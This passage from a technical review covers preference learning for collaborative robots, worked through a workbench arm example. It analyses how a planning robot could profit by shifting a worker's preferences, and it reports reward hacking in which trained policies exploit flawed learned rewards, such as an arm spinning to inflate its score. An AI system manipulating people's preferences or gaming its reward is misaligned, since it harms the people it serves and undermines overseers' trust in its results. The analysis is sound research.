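In the first of two studies, 22 people hid on a circle while a virtual robot tried to catch them, for a total of 15,000 rounds with each method. RILI caught them 37% more often than LILI. It also changed where they hid, and over the last 1,000 rounds they chose the half of the circle nearest the robot's starting point significantly more often with RILI, even though they were trying to get away.

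In the second study, a real arm worked with 11 people, one at a time. The arm and the person each chose a coloured block, and the arm tried to match the person's choice. It had practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated partners before its 30 rounds with each person. RILI matched 10 of the 11 people more often than LILI did. Parekh and Losey had asked these people to stick to one pattern, so the study shows that the arm could adjust to a new partner but provides little evidence about whether it could follow one who changes.

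The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found only seven works on truly mutual adaptation, and almost none that measured whether it improved the partnership over time.

### Changes of mind

When a worker reconsiders and wants something different, the arm should follow the new preference. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns people's moral judgements, calls such changes legitimate and suggests giving newer answers more weight. If the answers merely fluctuate, it recommends fitting the model with methods that resist noise. It adds that a gradual shift may mean a preference is still forming, in which case the later answers are the better guide.

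Asking about a preference can change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak. A worker who is nearly indifferent between A and B could settle on A partly because the arm kept asking. The arm should therefore ask what prompted a change before following it. "We have a deadline" is a good reason to switch, while "that's what it usually does" suggests the arm may have caused the change.

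### A robot that gains by changing the person

A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has a whole family of reward functions. The symbol θ (theta) stands for everything about the person that affects how they judge the robot now, including their beliefs and mood, and each value of θ has its own reward function. One rule governs how both the world and the person change:

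(next state, next θ) depend on (state, θ, action)

The robot's actions can therefore change how the person will judge its later actions.

In the arm example, suppose that five close passes in a row would turn a careful worker into one who cares mostly about speed, with weights (3, 1). The careful worker gets 2.0 from each delivery by route B and 1.3 from each by A. The changed worker gets 3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9 from A. Taking A for the first five deliveries loses 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 in reward, but every later delivery gains 0.9. From the ninth delivery on, the arm's total reward is higher than if it had always taken B. Over 100 deliveries it collects 282 by taking A throughout, compared with 200 for B. The arm arrives at this plan by predicting how the worker will react and adding up the reward, without any engineer telling it to change the worker's priorities.

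Whether this counts as success depends on whose preferences the arm uses to score the deliveries:

| Whose preferences count | B for 100 deliveries | A for 100 deliveries | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's at the start | 200 | 130 | Ignores a genuine change of mind |
| The worker's at each delivery | 200 | 282 | Rewards making the worker easier to please |
| The worker's at the end | 200 | 290 | Ignores what the worker wanted before the change |
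| Every version's, compared with carrying on as now (B) | Allowed | Forbidden | Often permits nothing new |

Carroll and colleagues find versions of the first three rules in existing methods. A system that learns a reward, freezes it and then maximises it uses the person's initial preferences. A recommender that maximises clicks uses the user's preferences at each moment, and ratings given afterwards resemble the final-preference rule. At a bench, the rough equivalents would be demonstrations recorded in the first week, button presses during the job, and questions at the end of a shift.

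A robot that judges outcomes by a worker's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence the worker. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical cooking game in which a person comes to like whichever job they do more often. The person starts out wanting to deliver plates. A robot that maximises their initial preference would block them from picking up an onion, in case they began to enjoy it. A robot that maximises their preference at each moment would block the plates until they switched to onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate, which gives them more to enjoy.

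The last rule in the table considers only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing for every version of the person, and picks one that no other such policy beats. It would let the arm adopt a faster route with a time score of 0.5 and the same clearance as B, because the careful worker would get 2.1 and the changed worker 2.3, both more than before. It would reject M, which gives the careful worker only 1.5. Kanwal and Tran object that in real settings this rule would often recommend doing nothing.

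Carroll and colleagues compare four more rules:

- *The preferences the person would have had without the robot.* This allows for natural change, but nobody can observe those preferences, and the rule gives no credit for helping someone improve on them.
- *The person's preferences at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop.* In most of the examples, only doing nothing satisfies this.
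- *The person's preferences now, looking one step ahead.* The arm would no longer plan to wear the worker down, but it could still do so by accident. It would also miss delayed costs, such as the trust it loses by rushing.
- *One preference that somebody has declared correct.* This works if the choice is right, but someone has to make it.

A better formula may not be enough to decide which changes the robot should follow. Carroll and colleagues describe two cases that are mathematically identical. In one, a system turns someone into a conspiracy theorist, who is then glad of the change. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired person to exercise, and the person is then glad to have been nudged. Most people would judge the two cases differently, but a rule based only on states, actions and rewards has to treat them the same way.

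The total of 282 in the arm example is also less reliable than it looks, because it adds scores from two versions of the worker as if they were on the same scale. Comparisons can't distinguish stronger preferences from more consistent answers, so an arm could raise its total by making the worker answer more consistently, without making them any happier.

A sensible default is for the arm to plan as if the worker's present weights will last, and to update its estimate of them only from feedback. Its plans then never depend on changing the worker's preferences, although it may still change them by accident. If the worker starts to prefer A after many close passes, the arm can go back to B for a few days and ask again. If the preference for A fades, it was probably habit, but if it lasts, it could be a real change of mind or a lasting effect of the close passes. The worker's reasons are then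 the best remaining evidence of which it is.

### Influence worth having

Banning all influence would rule out much of what makes a robot useful. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) define influence as robot behaviour that changes a person's strategy in a way that increases the robot's long-term reward. They cite factory robots that reduce idle time by changing how people work, robot arms whose handovers affect how people grasp objects, and methods that steer people towards safer outcomes. By this definition, an arm influences a worker if it presents a part slightly further back so that they don't have to reach across its path, and few people would object to that.

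Such influence tends to wear off. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that a common game-theoretic method became less effective as people learned to anticipate the robot, and that less predictable robots kept their influence longer. Unpredictability is a poor solution at a workbench, where people stay safe partly by knowing where the arm will go next. The 2025 framework instead has the robot predict how its actions will change the person's future strategy. It maintained influence better than earlier methods over more than 25 interactions in studies with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people driving a simulated car. But the framework defines successful influence as an increase in the robot's reward, so the benefit to the person depends entirely on whether that reward includes what they want.

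A physical robot may also be more persuasive than a computer. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found this, although comparisons of how much people trust robots and computers have had mixed results.

Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should limit it. Their proposals include limiting how much conflict a system may create between a person's short-term wants and their longer-term goals and values, and limiting how much the person, looking back at the end, would reject what happened. The second limit has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, because a person the robot has won over will approve. The first limit might catch the arm's close passes if the worker still thinks of themselves as careful, but nobody has yet shown how to measure that conflict at a workbench.

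Preferences can't settle every case, such as whether a robot should steer people towards safety. Suppose a hurried worker is used to route A and the arm gradually gets them used to B. Each delivery by B is worth 0.4 less under the worker's present weights, so a rule that every version of the worker must accept would forbid this, just as it forbids pushing a careful worker towards A. The argument for B is that it makes an injury less likely. An employer can act on that openly by setting a minimum clearance and telling the workers why, without having the arm change what anyone wants.

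## Weighing competing goals and people who disagree

A minimum clearance excludes any route that passes too close to the worker, whereas a weight on clearance always lets time saved make up for lost clearance. With a hurried worker's weights of (2, 1), a gain of 0.1 in the time score offsets a loss of 0.2 in clearance. A route that scored a perfect 1.0 for time but brushed against the worker (clearance 0) would therefore earn 2.0, as much as route A, though few hurried workers would accept that trade. A weighted sum describes modest trade-offs well, but it can misjudge extremes and rules out some sensible choices.

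### A route that no weights can pick

Someone who wants to avoid doing badly on either goal would choose route M, because the lower of its two scores is 0.45, compared with 0.4 for B and 0.2 for A. Yet no positive weights make M the best route overall. It comes closest when time gets 55% of the weight, where M scores 0.53 and A and B both score 0.58. At its present speed, M would need a clearance score above 0.56 for any weighting to favour it.

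M loses because a weighted sum takes only averages into account. An arm that alternated between A and B would average 0.65 for time and 0.5 for clearance, which beats M on both. But the arm would pass close to the worker on every second delivery, which this worker wants to avoid.

One route dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of routes that no other route dominates. A, B and M are on the front because any route that scores higher than one of them on one feature scores lower on the other. A route with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would not be on the front, because M scores higher on both features.

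*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows how easily this problem comes up. A robot had to get past two obstacles, trading path length against distance from the nearest obstacle. Weighted sums found only a small part of the Pareto front, and more finely spaced weights didn't help. The front can dent inwards whenever there is more than one way around an obstacle, and a weighted sum never picks a path inside the dent.

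Their alternative is the weighted maximum, which judges a path by whichever goal it serves worst:

cost = the larger of (time weight × time shortfall) and (clearance weight × clearance shortfall)

If a shortfall is 1 minus the score, equal weights give a penalty of 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.55 for M, so the arm takes M. M stays the best route as long as the weight on time is between about 0.9 and 2 times the weight on clearance. With this rule, every path on the Pareto front is best for some set of weights, and there are no more weights to learn than before.

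The disadvantage is computing time. For planners that search a network of possible positions, Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) tries to reduce the computing time. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) avoids choosing weights in advance by keeping all undominated trajectories in a single search. An engineer could also run an ordinary planner with many different weights, but Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, point out that evenly spaced weights often cover the front inefficiently.

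The choice of formula also affects what the robot learns. Suppose a worker always picks M over A and M over B. Under a weighted sum, M's advantages over the two routes add up to −0.1 × (time weight + clearance weight), so at least one must be negative if either weight is positive. If negative weights aren't allowed, the best fit sets both weights to zero, as if the worker were answering at random. A missing feature, such as the laptop under route A, can produce similar answers. The engineer can check for this by clearing the bench and asking again. A worker who was protecting the laptop will probably change their answers, but one who wants a balance will still pick M.

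### Limits, rankings and wishes

A hard limit removes unacceptable routes before the robot compares the rest. With a minimum clearance of 0.4, the arm can't take route A. The careful worker still gets B, while the hurried worker now gets M, which is worth 1.65 to them, compared with 1.6 for B. The limit lowers the hurried worker's reward by 0.35 per delivery, and it applies no matter how much time a prohibited route would save. Limits can also be too strict. If the employer required a clearance of 0.9, the arm would have no route and would have to wait.

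Ranking the goals is stricter still. If clearance comes first and time only breaks ties, the arm takes B. It would also give up B for a route with a clearance of 0.81, however long that route took. People who say "safety first" usually mean that the robot must be safe enough before speed counts at all, and a limit expresses that better than a ranking.

Some wishes are about events rather than amounts, such as wanting the cupboards closed at the end. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) treats the task as a fixed goal and each wish as a soft constraint, which a plan should satisfy if it can. In the study, a simulated robot set a table in a kitchen. From ten comparisons, a neural network predicted how the person wanted the cupboards left, how many the robot should open or close, and the order in which it should do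 its jobs.

With error-free answers, the network got all three wishes right 72% of the time, while a much simpler method, picking any set of wishes that fitted every answer, was right 90% of the time. When the answers contained a few mistakes, the network did better than the simpler method, at 65% against 53%. But at β = 1, which Narcomey and colleagues call a typical noise level, the best version of the network was right only 22% of the time. All the users were simulated. The method also can't learn which wish someone would rather give up, because it counts every wish equally.

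A robot can also train one policy that takes the weights as an input. Someone can then change the weights between deliveries without retraining the policy, which is useful when several workers share a robot arm.

| Method | What the arm does | When it suits a shared bench |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Takes B | Trading small amounts of time and comfort |
| Weighted maximum, equal weights | Takes M | The worker wants neither goal badly served |
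| Clearance of at least 0.4, then the fastest | Takes M | Safety |
| Clearance first, time only for ties | Takes B | Rarely, unless one goal really does outweigh any amount of the other |
| Soft constraints | Depends on the wish | Yes-or-no wishes, such as leaving a drawer closed |
| Policy with weights as an input | Changes with the weights | Several workers, or priorities that change during a shift |

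For most workbenches, it makes sense to combine a hard safety limit with learned weights for the other goals. The engineer should set the limit from the risk of injury rather than learn it from comparisons, because a few mistaken answers shouldn't be able to move it. The robot also has to check the limit against the worker's current position, not the predicted one.

### Priorities that depend on the situation

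Someone may weigh the same goals differently depending on what has just happened. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, give the example of a driver who becomes competitive after another car cuts in. Their model, called reward dynamics, has a separate reward for each of the person's modes and a rule for moving between modes. With two modes, calm and rushed, and no built-in tendency towards either, the rule is

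P(rushed next) = exp(U for rushed) / [exp(U for rushed) + exp(U for calm)]

Here U is a weighted sum of the features of what the person just experienced, with different weights for each mode. Suppose U is 1 higher for "rushed" than for "calm" after a late part, and 2 lower after a punctual one. The worker is then rushed with probability 0.73 after a late part and 0.12 after a punctual one. If they have the careful worker's weights when calm and the hurried worker's when rushed, they pick B over A 44% of the time after a late part and 74% of the time after a punctual one. If half the parts are late, the worker picks B 59% of the time overall, and a robot that ignores the effect of late parts treats the other choices as noise.

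Basu and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that separate comparisons can't recover a mixture of rewards like this, so they link their questions. Each series begins with a short clip that sets the scene. The person chooses between two ways of continuing from it, then between two ways of continuing from that choice.

In simulated driving, the method recovered both rewards, even when the users made mistakes. It was slower to learn the rule for switching between them, and some simulations ran for 2,000 questions. The evidence from real people is much weaker. For each of ten people, the average reward differed by only 6% to 12% between the two learned modes, and people's ratings of the resulting driving didn't depend significantly on the mode they should have been in. Basu and colleagues suggest that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry, and that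 legal driving leaves little room for different styles. It's also possible that most people's priorities don't shift much.

The engineer can tell this kind of shift from a lasting change by checking whether the old answers come back when the situation does. Suppose a worker compares A and B twice each morning and twice each afternoon for four days, picking B every morning and A every afternoon. If the worker's preference had changed only once, at least six of the 16 answers would be mistakes. With a 5% error rate and the same allowance for choosing the date afterwards as in the tests for lasting change, that explanation has a log-likelihood of −21.2. A rule based on the time of day scores −0.8, or −3.8 after a fair allowance for trying 20 possible explanations before finding it.

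The arm should discount old answers after a lasting change, but if it did that with this worker, it would have to relearn their morning preference every day. It should instead keep two sets of weights and record the situation with each answer. The guide robot would need to do the same for the blind participant who let it speak for him mainly when the museum was noisy. But two sets of weights need roughly twice as many answers, so it makes sense to start with one and split it only if the answers clearly vary with the situation.

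### Asking about one criterion at a time

It is hard to say which of two movements is better when one is faster and the other is tidier. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) have people compare two videos on several named criteria, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene, instead of asking which is better overall. In one task, people made up the criteria themselves and used 41 different labels.

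A single reward network takes the name of a criterion and scores the whole movement on it. Training minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the criteria. The policy then trains on recorded movements and their scores, so it learns what fast and careful movements look like. Users ask the policy for high scores on the criteria they care about.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka arm, with 20 attempts per task. They compared it with a version that learned from overall judgements, and with one that copied demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

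| Task | Separate criteria | Overall judgements | Copying successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |

The overall-judgement version had about as many labels in total, except for the shorts, where collecting that many would have taken too long. The bowl task also favours the new method, because nobody can specify which bowl the other policies should use. Without that task, the averages are 73%, 39% and 40%, still a large difference.

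Keeping the criteria separate also let the robot combine behaviours it had never seen together. In the simulated recordings, an arm put a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When asked to place the nut quickly on the right peg, the policy took 253 steps, compared with about 390 for policies trained on overall judgements.

People gave each label about 1.85 times faster when they judged a pair of videos on several criteria, because they watched the pair only once. But judging five criteria would still take about 2.7 times as long per pair as giving a single overall judgement. People's criteria also shifted as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether it made each fold at all, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment. A robot that learned from overall judgements could easily treat this shift as a change in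 preferences.

This method is most useful for qualities that are hard to measure, such as neatness. It would help little with the choice between A and B, because everyone agrees that A is faster and B keeps further away. That choice depends on how much clearance a worker would give up for speed, which the arm can't learn from separate answers about speed and clearance. Someone also still has to decide which scores to ask for, which Torne and colleagues list as an open problem.

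### Preferences about who does what

People also have preferences about their own share of the work. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, use the example of unloading a dishwasher with a robot. The person would rather handle the glasses themselves, and the robot is safest with plates. The team's reward is a sum of three parts:

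team reward = task reward + person's reward for their own actions + robot's reward for its own actions

The robot knows the task's part of the reward and its own, and learns the person's part while they work. It uses Bayesian IRL, assuming that the person chooses each action expecting the robot to respond in the best possible way. Separating the parts matters because people work around a robot's weaknesses. A worker who always fetches the heavy housings because the gripper can't hold them doesn't necessarily like carrying heavy things.

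Five people tried this in an online game where partners cleared away objects, some of which took both of them to clear. In the last of three rounds, teams earned 72% of the best possible reward with the basic method and 86% with a version that also steered towards informative situations. They earned 62% with maximum-entropy IRL, which learned one combined reward, and 48% with a robot that assumed the person was teaching it. Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests because there were so few participants. In their simulations, the information-seeking version was not significantly better than the basic one.

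The person's reward in this model covers only their own actions, so the model could learn that a worker prefers to fit the screws, but not that they want the arm to keep its distance.

### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose a careful and a hurried worker use the same arm on different shifts, and the arm learns one reward for both. With their average weights of (1.5, 1.5), route A has a reward of 1.65, B has 1.8 and M has 1.575. The arm takes B, which is the careful worker's favourite and the hurried worker's last choice. It takes B whenever more than 36% of the workers are careful. In a team of ten with four careful workers, the other six would get the route they like least.

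Averages also depend on how consistently people answer. The robot can't use comparisons to separate the size of someone's weights from their β, so if it assumed β = 2, a hurried worker who answered with β = 4 would appear to have weights of (4, 2). The average with the careful worker would become (2.5, 2), and the arm would switch to A only because the hurried worker answered more consistently than the robot assumed.

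Economists have several measures of how well a decision serves a group. Utilitarian welfare is the average reward. Egalitarian welfare looks only at the people who are worst off. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which falls when rewards are unequal. They can disagree, as in a team of one careful and four hurried workers:

| Plan | Average | Worst-off worker | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
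| A for everyone | 1.86 | 1.3 | 1.83 |
| B for everyone | 1.68 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| M for everyone | 1.62 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| Each worker's favourite | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the arm must use one route for everyone, A scores best on the average and the geometric mean, but the worst-off worker does best under B. If the arm can tell who is at the bench, it can use the route that worker prefers.

### Grouping similar people

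Learning a separate reward for each person takes a lot of feedback from everyone. It also requires testing a separate policy for each person, which is a burden for products that need regulatory approval, such as powered exoskeletons. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward for each group from labels that mark single clips as good or bad.

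1. **Learn to describe movements.** A network called the encoder trains on everyone's recordings to predict how each action will change the robot's state. It doesn't use the labels, so people's mistakes can't affect it. PREC then freezes it.
2. **Assign each user to a group.** Each group has its own small network that turns the encoder's description into a reward. PREC calculates how probable a user's labels are under each group's reward, and puts the user in the group that explains them best.
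3. **Update each group's reward.** The group's network trains on its members' labels at full weight and on everyone else's at a weight of 0.05. PREC calls this a leaky update. It keeps a group with few members from fitting their mistakes.

PREC repeats the last two steps eight times, then trains one policy per group. The arm could use comparisons to assign workers to groups in much the same way. If a worker answers B, B, A, B, those answers have a likelihood of 0.10 under the careful group's reward and 0.02 under the hurried group's, so the worker joins the careful group.

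The leak puts unusual users at a disadvantage. Suppose 30 users give 50 labels each and one user is alone in a group. That user's labels have a total weight of 50, but the other 29 users' labels have a total weight of 72.5, so the group's reward would mostly reflect everyone else. If the group had two members, their labels would outweigh the rest by 100 to 70.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users on four simulated walking and running robots. Each user weighed three features, such as stability and energy efficiency, and gave 50 or 100 labels depending on the robot. In the noisy tests, errors adapted from the B-Pref teachers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

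The groups were checked with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when people's true weights form tight, well-separated groups and falls below zero when many people are in the wrong group.

| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Best alternative | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Separate network for each user, then grouping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

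The best alternatives had access to the true features, which PREC did not. With two groups, this access let them nearly match PREC, but with five groups PREC performed much better. PREC uses other people's labels while it is still assigning each person to a group, whereas the alternatives must first estimate each person's preferences from 50 labels.

With error-free labels, PREC with three or five groups scored highest on all three welfare measures for every robot, and it kept most of this advantage when the labels contained mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured egalitarian welfare as the average for the worst-off 30% of users. On one walking robot, this average was 0.48 with the full method and 0.19 without the encoder and the leak. On a running robot, it was 0.57 with the full method and 0.56 without them.

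The advantage of grouping users depends on how many labels each one gives. On a hopping robot, PREC clearly beat both a single shared reward and separate rewards for each user when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, separate rewards gave the highest average and Nash welfare. Few workers would label 500 clips, so grouping looks like the better choice for most workplaces.

No real users or physical robots took part, and the scripted users made the problem easier than it would be in a real workplace. Their weights always added up to 1 and their features ran from 0 to 1, so their scores were already on a common scale. Real workers' scores aren't, which makes it hard to calculate a meaningful average or tell which worker is worst off. The scripted users' preferences also stayed fixed, while a real worker's might change enough that the worker needs to move to another group.

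### A model for each person

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes VPL, a method that shares data across people without sorting them into groups. One network converts a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, called a hidden variable. The reward network and the policy both take this variable as an input, so the same networks produce different behaviour for different people. The robot can also choose questions that help it estimate a new person's variable quickly. The experiments covered three simulated robot environments and two language tasks.

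VPL can fit people who fall between groups. Someone with weights of (1.5, 1.5) loses 0.15 per delivery if PREC puts them in the hurried group and the arm takes A instead of B. With VPL, their variable could lie between those of the other two workers.

VPL may need more data to learn different rewards for different people. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that when people give few comparisons and the reward network is very flexible, VPL can learn to ignore the hidden variable. Everyone then gets the same reward, which is the problem VPL was meant to solve. The paper's remedy creates an imaginary counterpart for each person, with the opposite answers, and uses the pair to guide the network that produces the variable. This reduced the problem and improved predictions.

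VPL also did worse than PREC in the tests on simulated robots. But Kim, Lee and colleagues had to change several parts of VPL to make it work with good-or-bad labels, so the comparison is better evidence about sparse labels than about which method is better in general. An engineer can run a simple check by feeding the arm's reward network the careful worker's variable and then the hurried worker's. If the rewards for A and B barely change, the network isn't using the variable.

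### Two people and one decision

Neither grouping people nor modelling each person separately helps when two people want different things from the same action. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that gives older adults balance and walking tests. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it, but the person being tested may not.

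In their system, both people give reasons, and the robot adds its own observations. Each reason starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and it can support or attack an option or another reason. To find the strength of an option, the robot first adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers, which gives E. Then

strength = base + (1 − base) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

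strength = base − base × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

In one example, every base score is 0.5. The caregiver has two reasons to repeat the test: the robot sometimes fails to measure it accurately, and people deserve a second chance. The person being tested has one reason not to repeat it, a lack of time. For "repeat", E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for "don't repeat". The robot then sees the person lose their balance. That observation supports a new reason against repeating the test, the risk of a fall, and raises that reason's strength to 0.6. E for "repeat" drops to −0.1 and its strength to 0.495, compared with 0.505 for "don't repeat", so the robot changes its decision to "don't repeat".

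Anyone can trace this decision to the reasons behind it, unlike a neural network's output, and the robot needs no retraining when someone adds a new reason. But adding up the scores favors whoever lists more reasons. If the caregiver had offered a third reason with a score of 0.5, "repeat" would have won by 0.57 to 0.43, even though the person had just lost their balance. A risk of falling should be a hard limit here, and arguably a person's refusal to take a physical test should be too.

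The base scores can also bias the result. Civit and colleagues note that giving a caregiver's medical reasons more weight could improve decisions but also systematically override the person in their care. They developed the reasons with healthcare professionals and care recipients, but the results are worked examples and calculations over possible combinations of reasons. Nobody has yet tested whether people would accept the robot's decisions.

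Two workers who share a bench could at least take turns. If the arm alternates between A and B, the careful worker averages 1.65 per delivery and the hurried one 1.8. Both do better than they would with M, and the lower of the two averages is slightly higher than it would be with B every time. The arm would have to signal which route it would take next.

Even this treats clearance as something the two workers share. If route A passes only the careful worker's hands, the hurried worker's answers show how much of their own clearance they would trade for speed, but not how much of a colleague's they have a right to trade. A fairer rule would let both workers say how much speed matters, but let whoever the arm passes decide how close it may come, within the safety limit.

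## Testing a learned reward

An arm that alternates between two workers' preferred routes must have learned both workers' rewards correctly, and its confidence in those rewards is not evidence that they are correct. An engineer can test the rewards first with checks that need only stored answers and last with people beside a moving arm, so that a bad reward fails before anyone stands near the arm.

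### Agreement with held-out answers

The cheapest check is to set some of the worker's answers aside, train on the rest, and count how often the learned reward ranks the unused pairs as the worker did. Mistakes in the test answers limit this score. Suppose the reward ranks 90% of pairs the way the worker really would, and a random 20% of the test labels are wrong. The reward agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

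0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Even a perfect reward would score only 80%. An engineer who knows the flip rate e, perhaps from repeated questions, can undo its effect:

true accuracy = (measured agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here that gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.90. The division also magnifies sampling error. With 100 test answers, the measured 74% is uncertain by about 9 points either way, and the corrected 90% by about 14. The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 76% to 100%.

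The correction assumes that the worker's mistakes are independent of the reward's, but both may be more error-prone on routes that look alike. If the reward's errors all fall on pairs that the worker also got wrong, the measured agreement is 90% and the corrected accuracy is an impossible 117%. If none of them do, the agreement is 70% and the corrected accuracy is 83%, which is wrong but looks reasonable. The test can't detect a mistake the worker makes every time, because the test answers contain it too.

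Agreement also depends on which pairs are tested. Even the careful worker's true reward would agree with only 80% of their answers about B and A, and 60% of those about M and A. A reported agreement of 90% may only mean that the test used easy pairs.

### Regret and reward distances

Regret measures how much true reward the robot loses through errors in its learned reward. It is the true reward of the best available trajectory minus that of the one the robot chooses. Dennler and colleagues report both regret and alignment in their simulations. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.

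Two learned rewards can have similar alignment but very different regret. The careful worker's weights are (1, 2). If the arm learns (1, 1), alignment is 0.95, and the arm takes route B with zero regret. If it learns (1.3, 1), alignment is still 0.90, but the arm takes route A with a regret of 0.7.

Other measures compare two reward functions directly, without training a policy. The best known, EPIC, ignores differences that can't affect behaviour, such as doubling every reward, and measures how well the two rewards correlate over a chosen set of situations. When each route gets a single score, the distance is

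√((1 − correlation) / 2)

so 0 means the rewards are equivalent and 1 means they are opposites.

Test results depend heavily on the situations chosen. Suppose the arm has wrongly learned the careful worker's weights for the hurried worker. With the laptop under route A, the distance between the true and learned rewards is 0.39, and the regret is only 0.05. If the worker moves the laptop under route B, the distance rises to 1.00 and the regret to 1.9, although the learned reward hasn't changed.

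In Tien and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, rewards learned from noisy answers looked closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean answers when measured on the movements used to train the reward. But they were further from it when measured on the movements the robots made after training.

*STARC* (2023) also proves that EPIC doesn't bound the kind of regret that usually matters in practice, and offers distances that do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that these distances put both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, so worst-case regret is low when the distance is small and high when it is large. All of these measures need the true reward, which an engineer has in simulation but not with a real worker. The closest substitute is to ask the worker to compare the arm's chosen movement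 with the best alternative anyone can find.

### How training exploits errors

The feeding robot's reward passed its held-out test but failed on movements that nobody had compared, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a change of distribution. In the same experiments by Tien's group, the reaching robot folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. The learned reward scored this at 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a robot trained on the true reward. In the training data, faster movements happened to score very slightly better, and nobody had compared anything as fast as the spin. When Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising the robot for straying from the training data, it exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse.

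A policy's success rate can rise during training even when the learned reward is flawed. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. When a policy was trained with one of these models to open a drawer, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object. The same thing happened with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

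Their explanation is that a failure becomes more common if it scores above the failures it can replace. Suppose a reward gives the arm 0.9 for bringing the right part, 0.6 for bringing the wrong part and 0.1 for dropping a part. This reward ranks success above both failures, so it passes the held-out test. But when the arm can't find the right part, it can score only 0.6 or 0.1, so training teaches it to bring the wrong one. Successes can increase at the same time, because some drops become correct deliveries. An engineer can check for this problem before training by grouping the robot's existing failures by type and comparing their scores.

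*RoboReward* (2026), however, found a strong correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out trajectories and how well robots learned from it. I think the two findings are compatible, because accuracy can be a decent way to choose between reward models without guaranteeing that robots will learn well from any particular one. The second model in the wrong-object experiments was itself a RoboReward model.

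### Stress tests with mistakes and changes

In simulation, the engineer knows the true reward weights and can violate one assumption at a time. The scripted teachers from Lee and colleagues are a good start for testing the effect of mistakes, with 10% to 40% of their answers wrong, the range Li and colleagues used. The errors should be random in some runs and concentrated on similar-looking clips in others.

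In a planned-switch run, the simulated worker answers as a careful person would for a while, then switches without warning to answering as a hurried one, and later switches back. Two more runs serve as controls. In one, nothing changes, so any change the robot reports is a false alarm. In the other, an object on the bench moves but the worker's weights stay the same.

A new priority, such as a laptop appearing under route A, is a harder test. No weighting of time and clearance is correct any more, so it is a bad sign if the robot quickly settles on new weights. The engineer should record how long the robot takes to lower its confidence or ask for help.

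Delays and false alarms can be compared by how much reward each loses. Suppose the worker gives one answer per delivery, and the arm switches to route A after a set number of A answers in a row and back to B after the same number of B answers in a row. The hurried worker loses 0.4 in reward for each delivery before the arm switches, and a careful worker loses 0.7 for each delivery after a false alarm until it switches back.

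| Answers in a row needed | Reward lost per real change to "hurried" | False alarms per 1,000 deliveries to a careful worker | Reward lost to those false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 30 | 59 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 1 | 6 |

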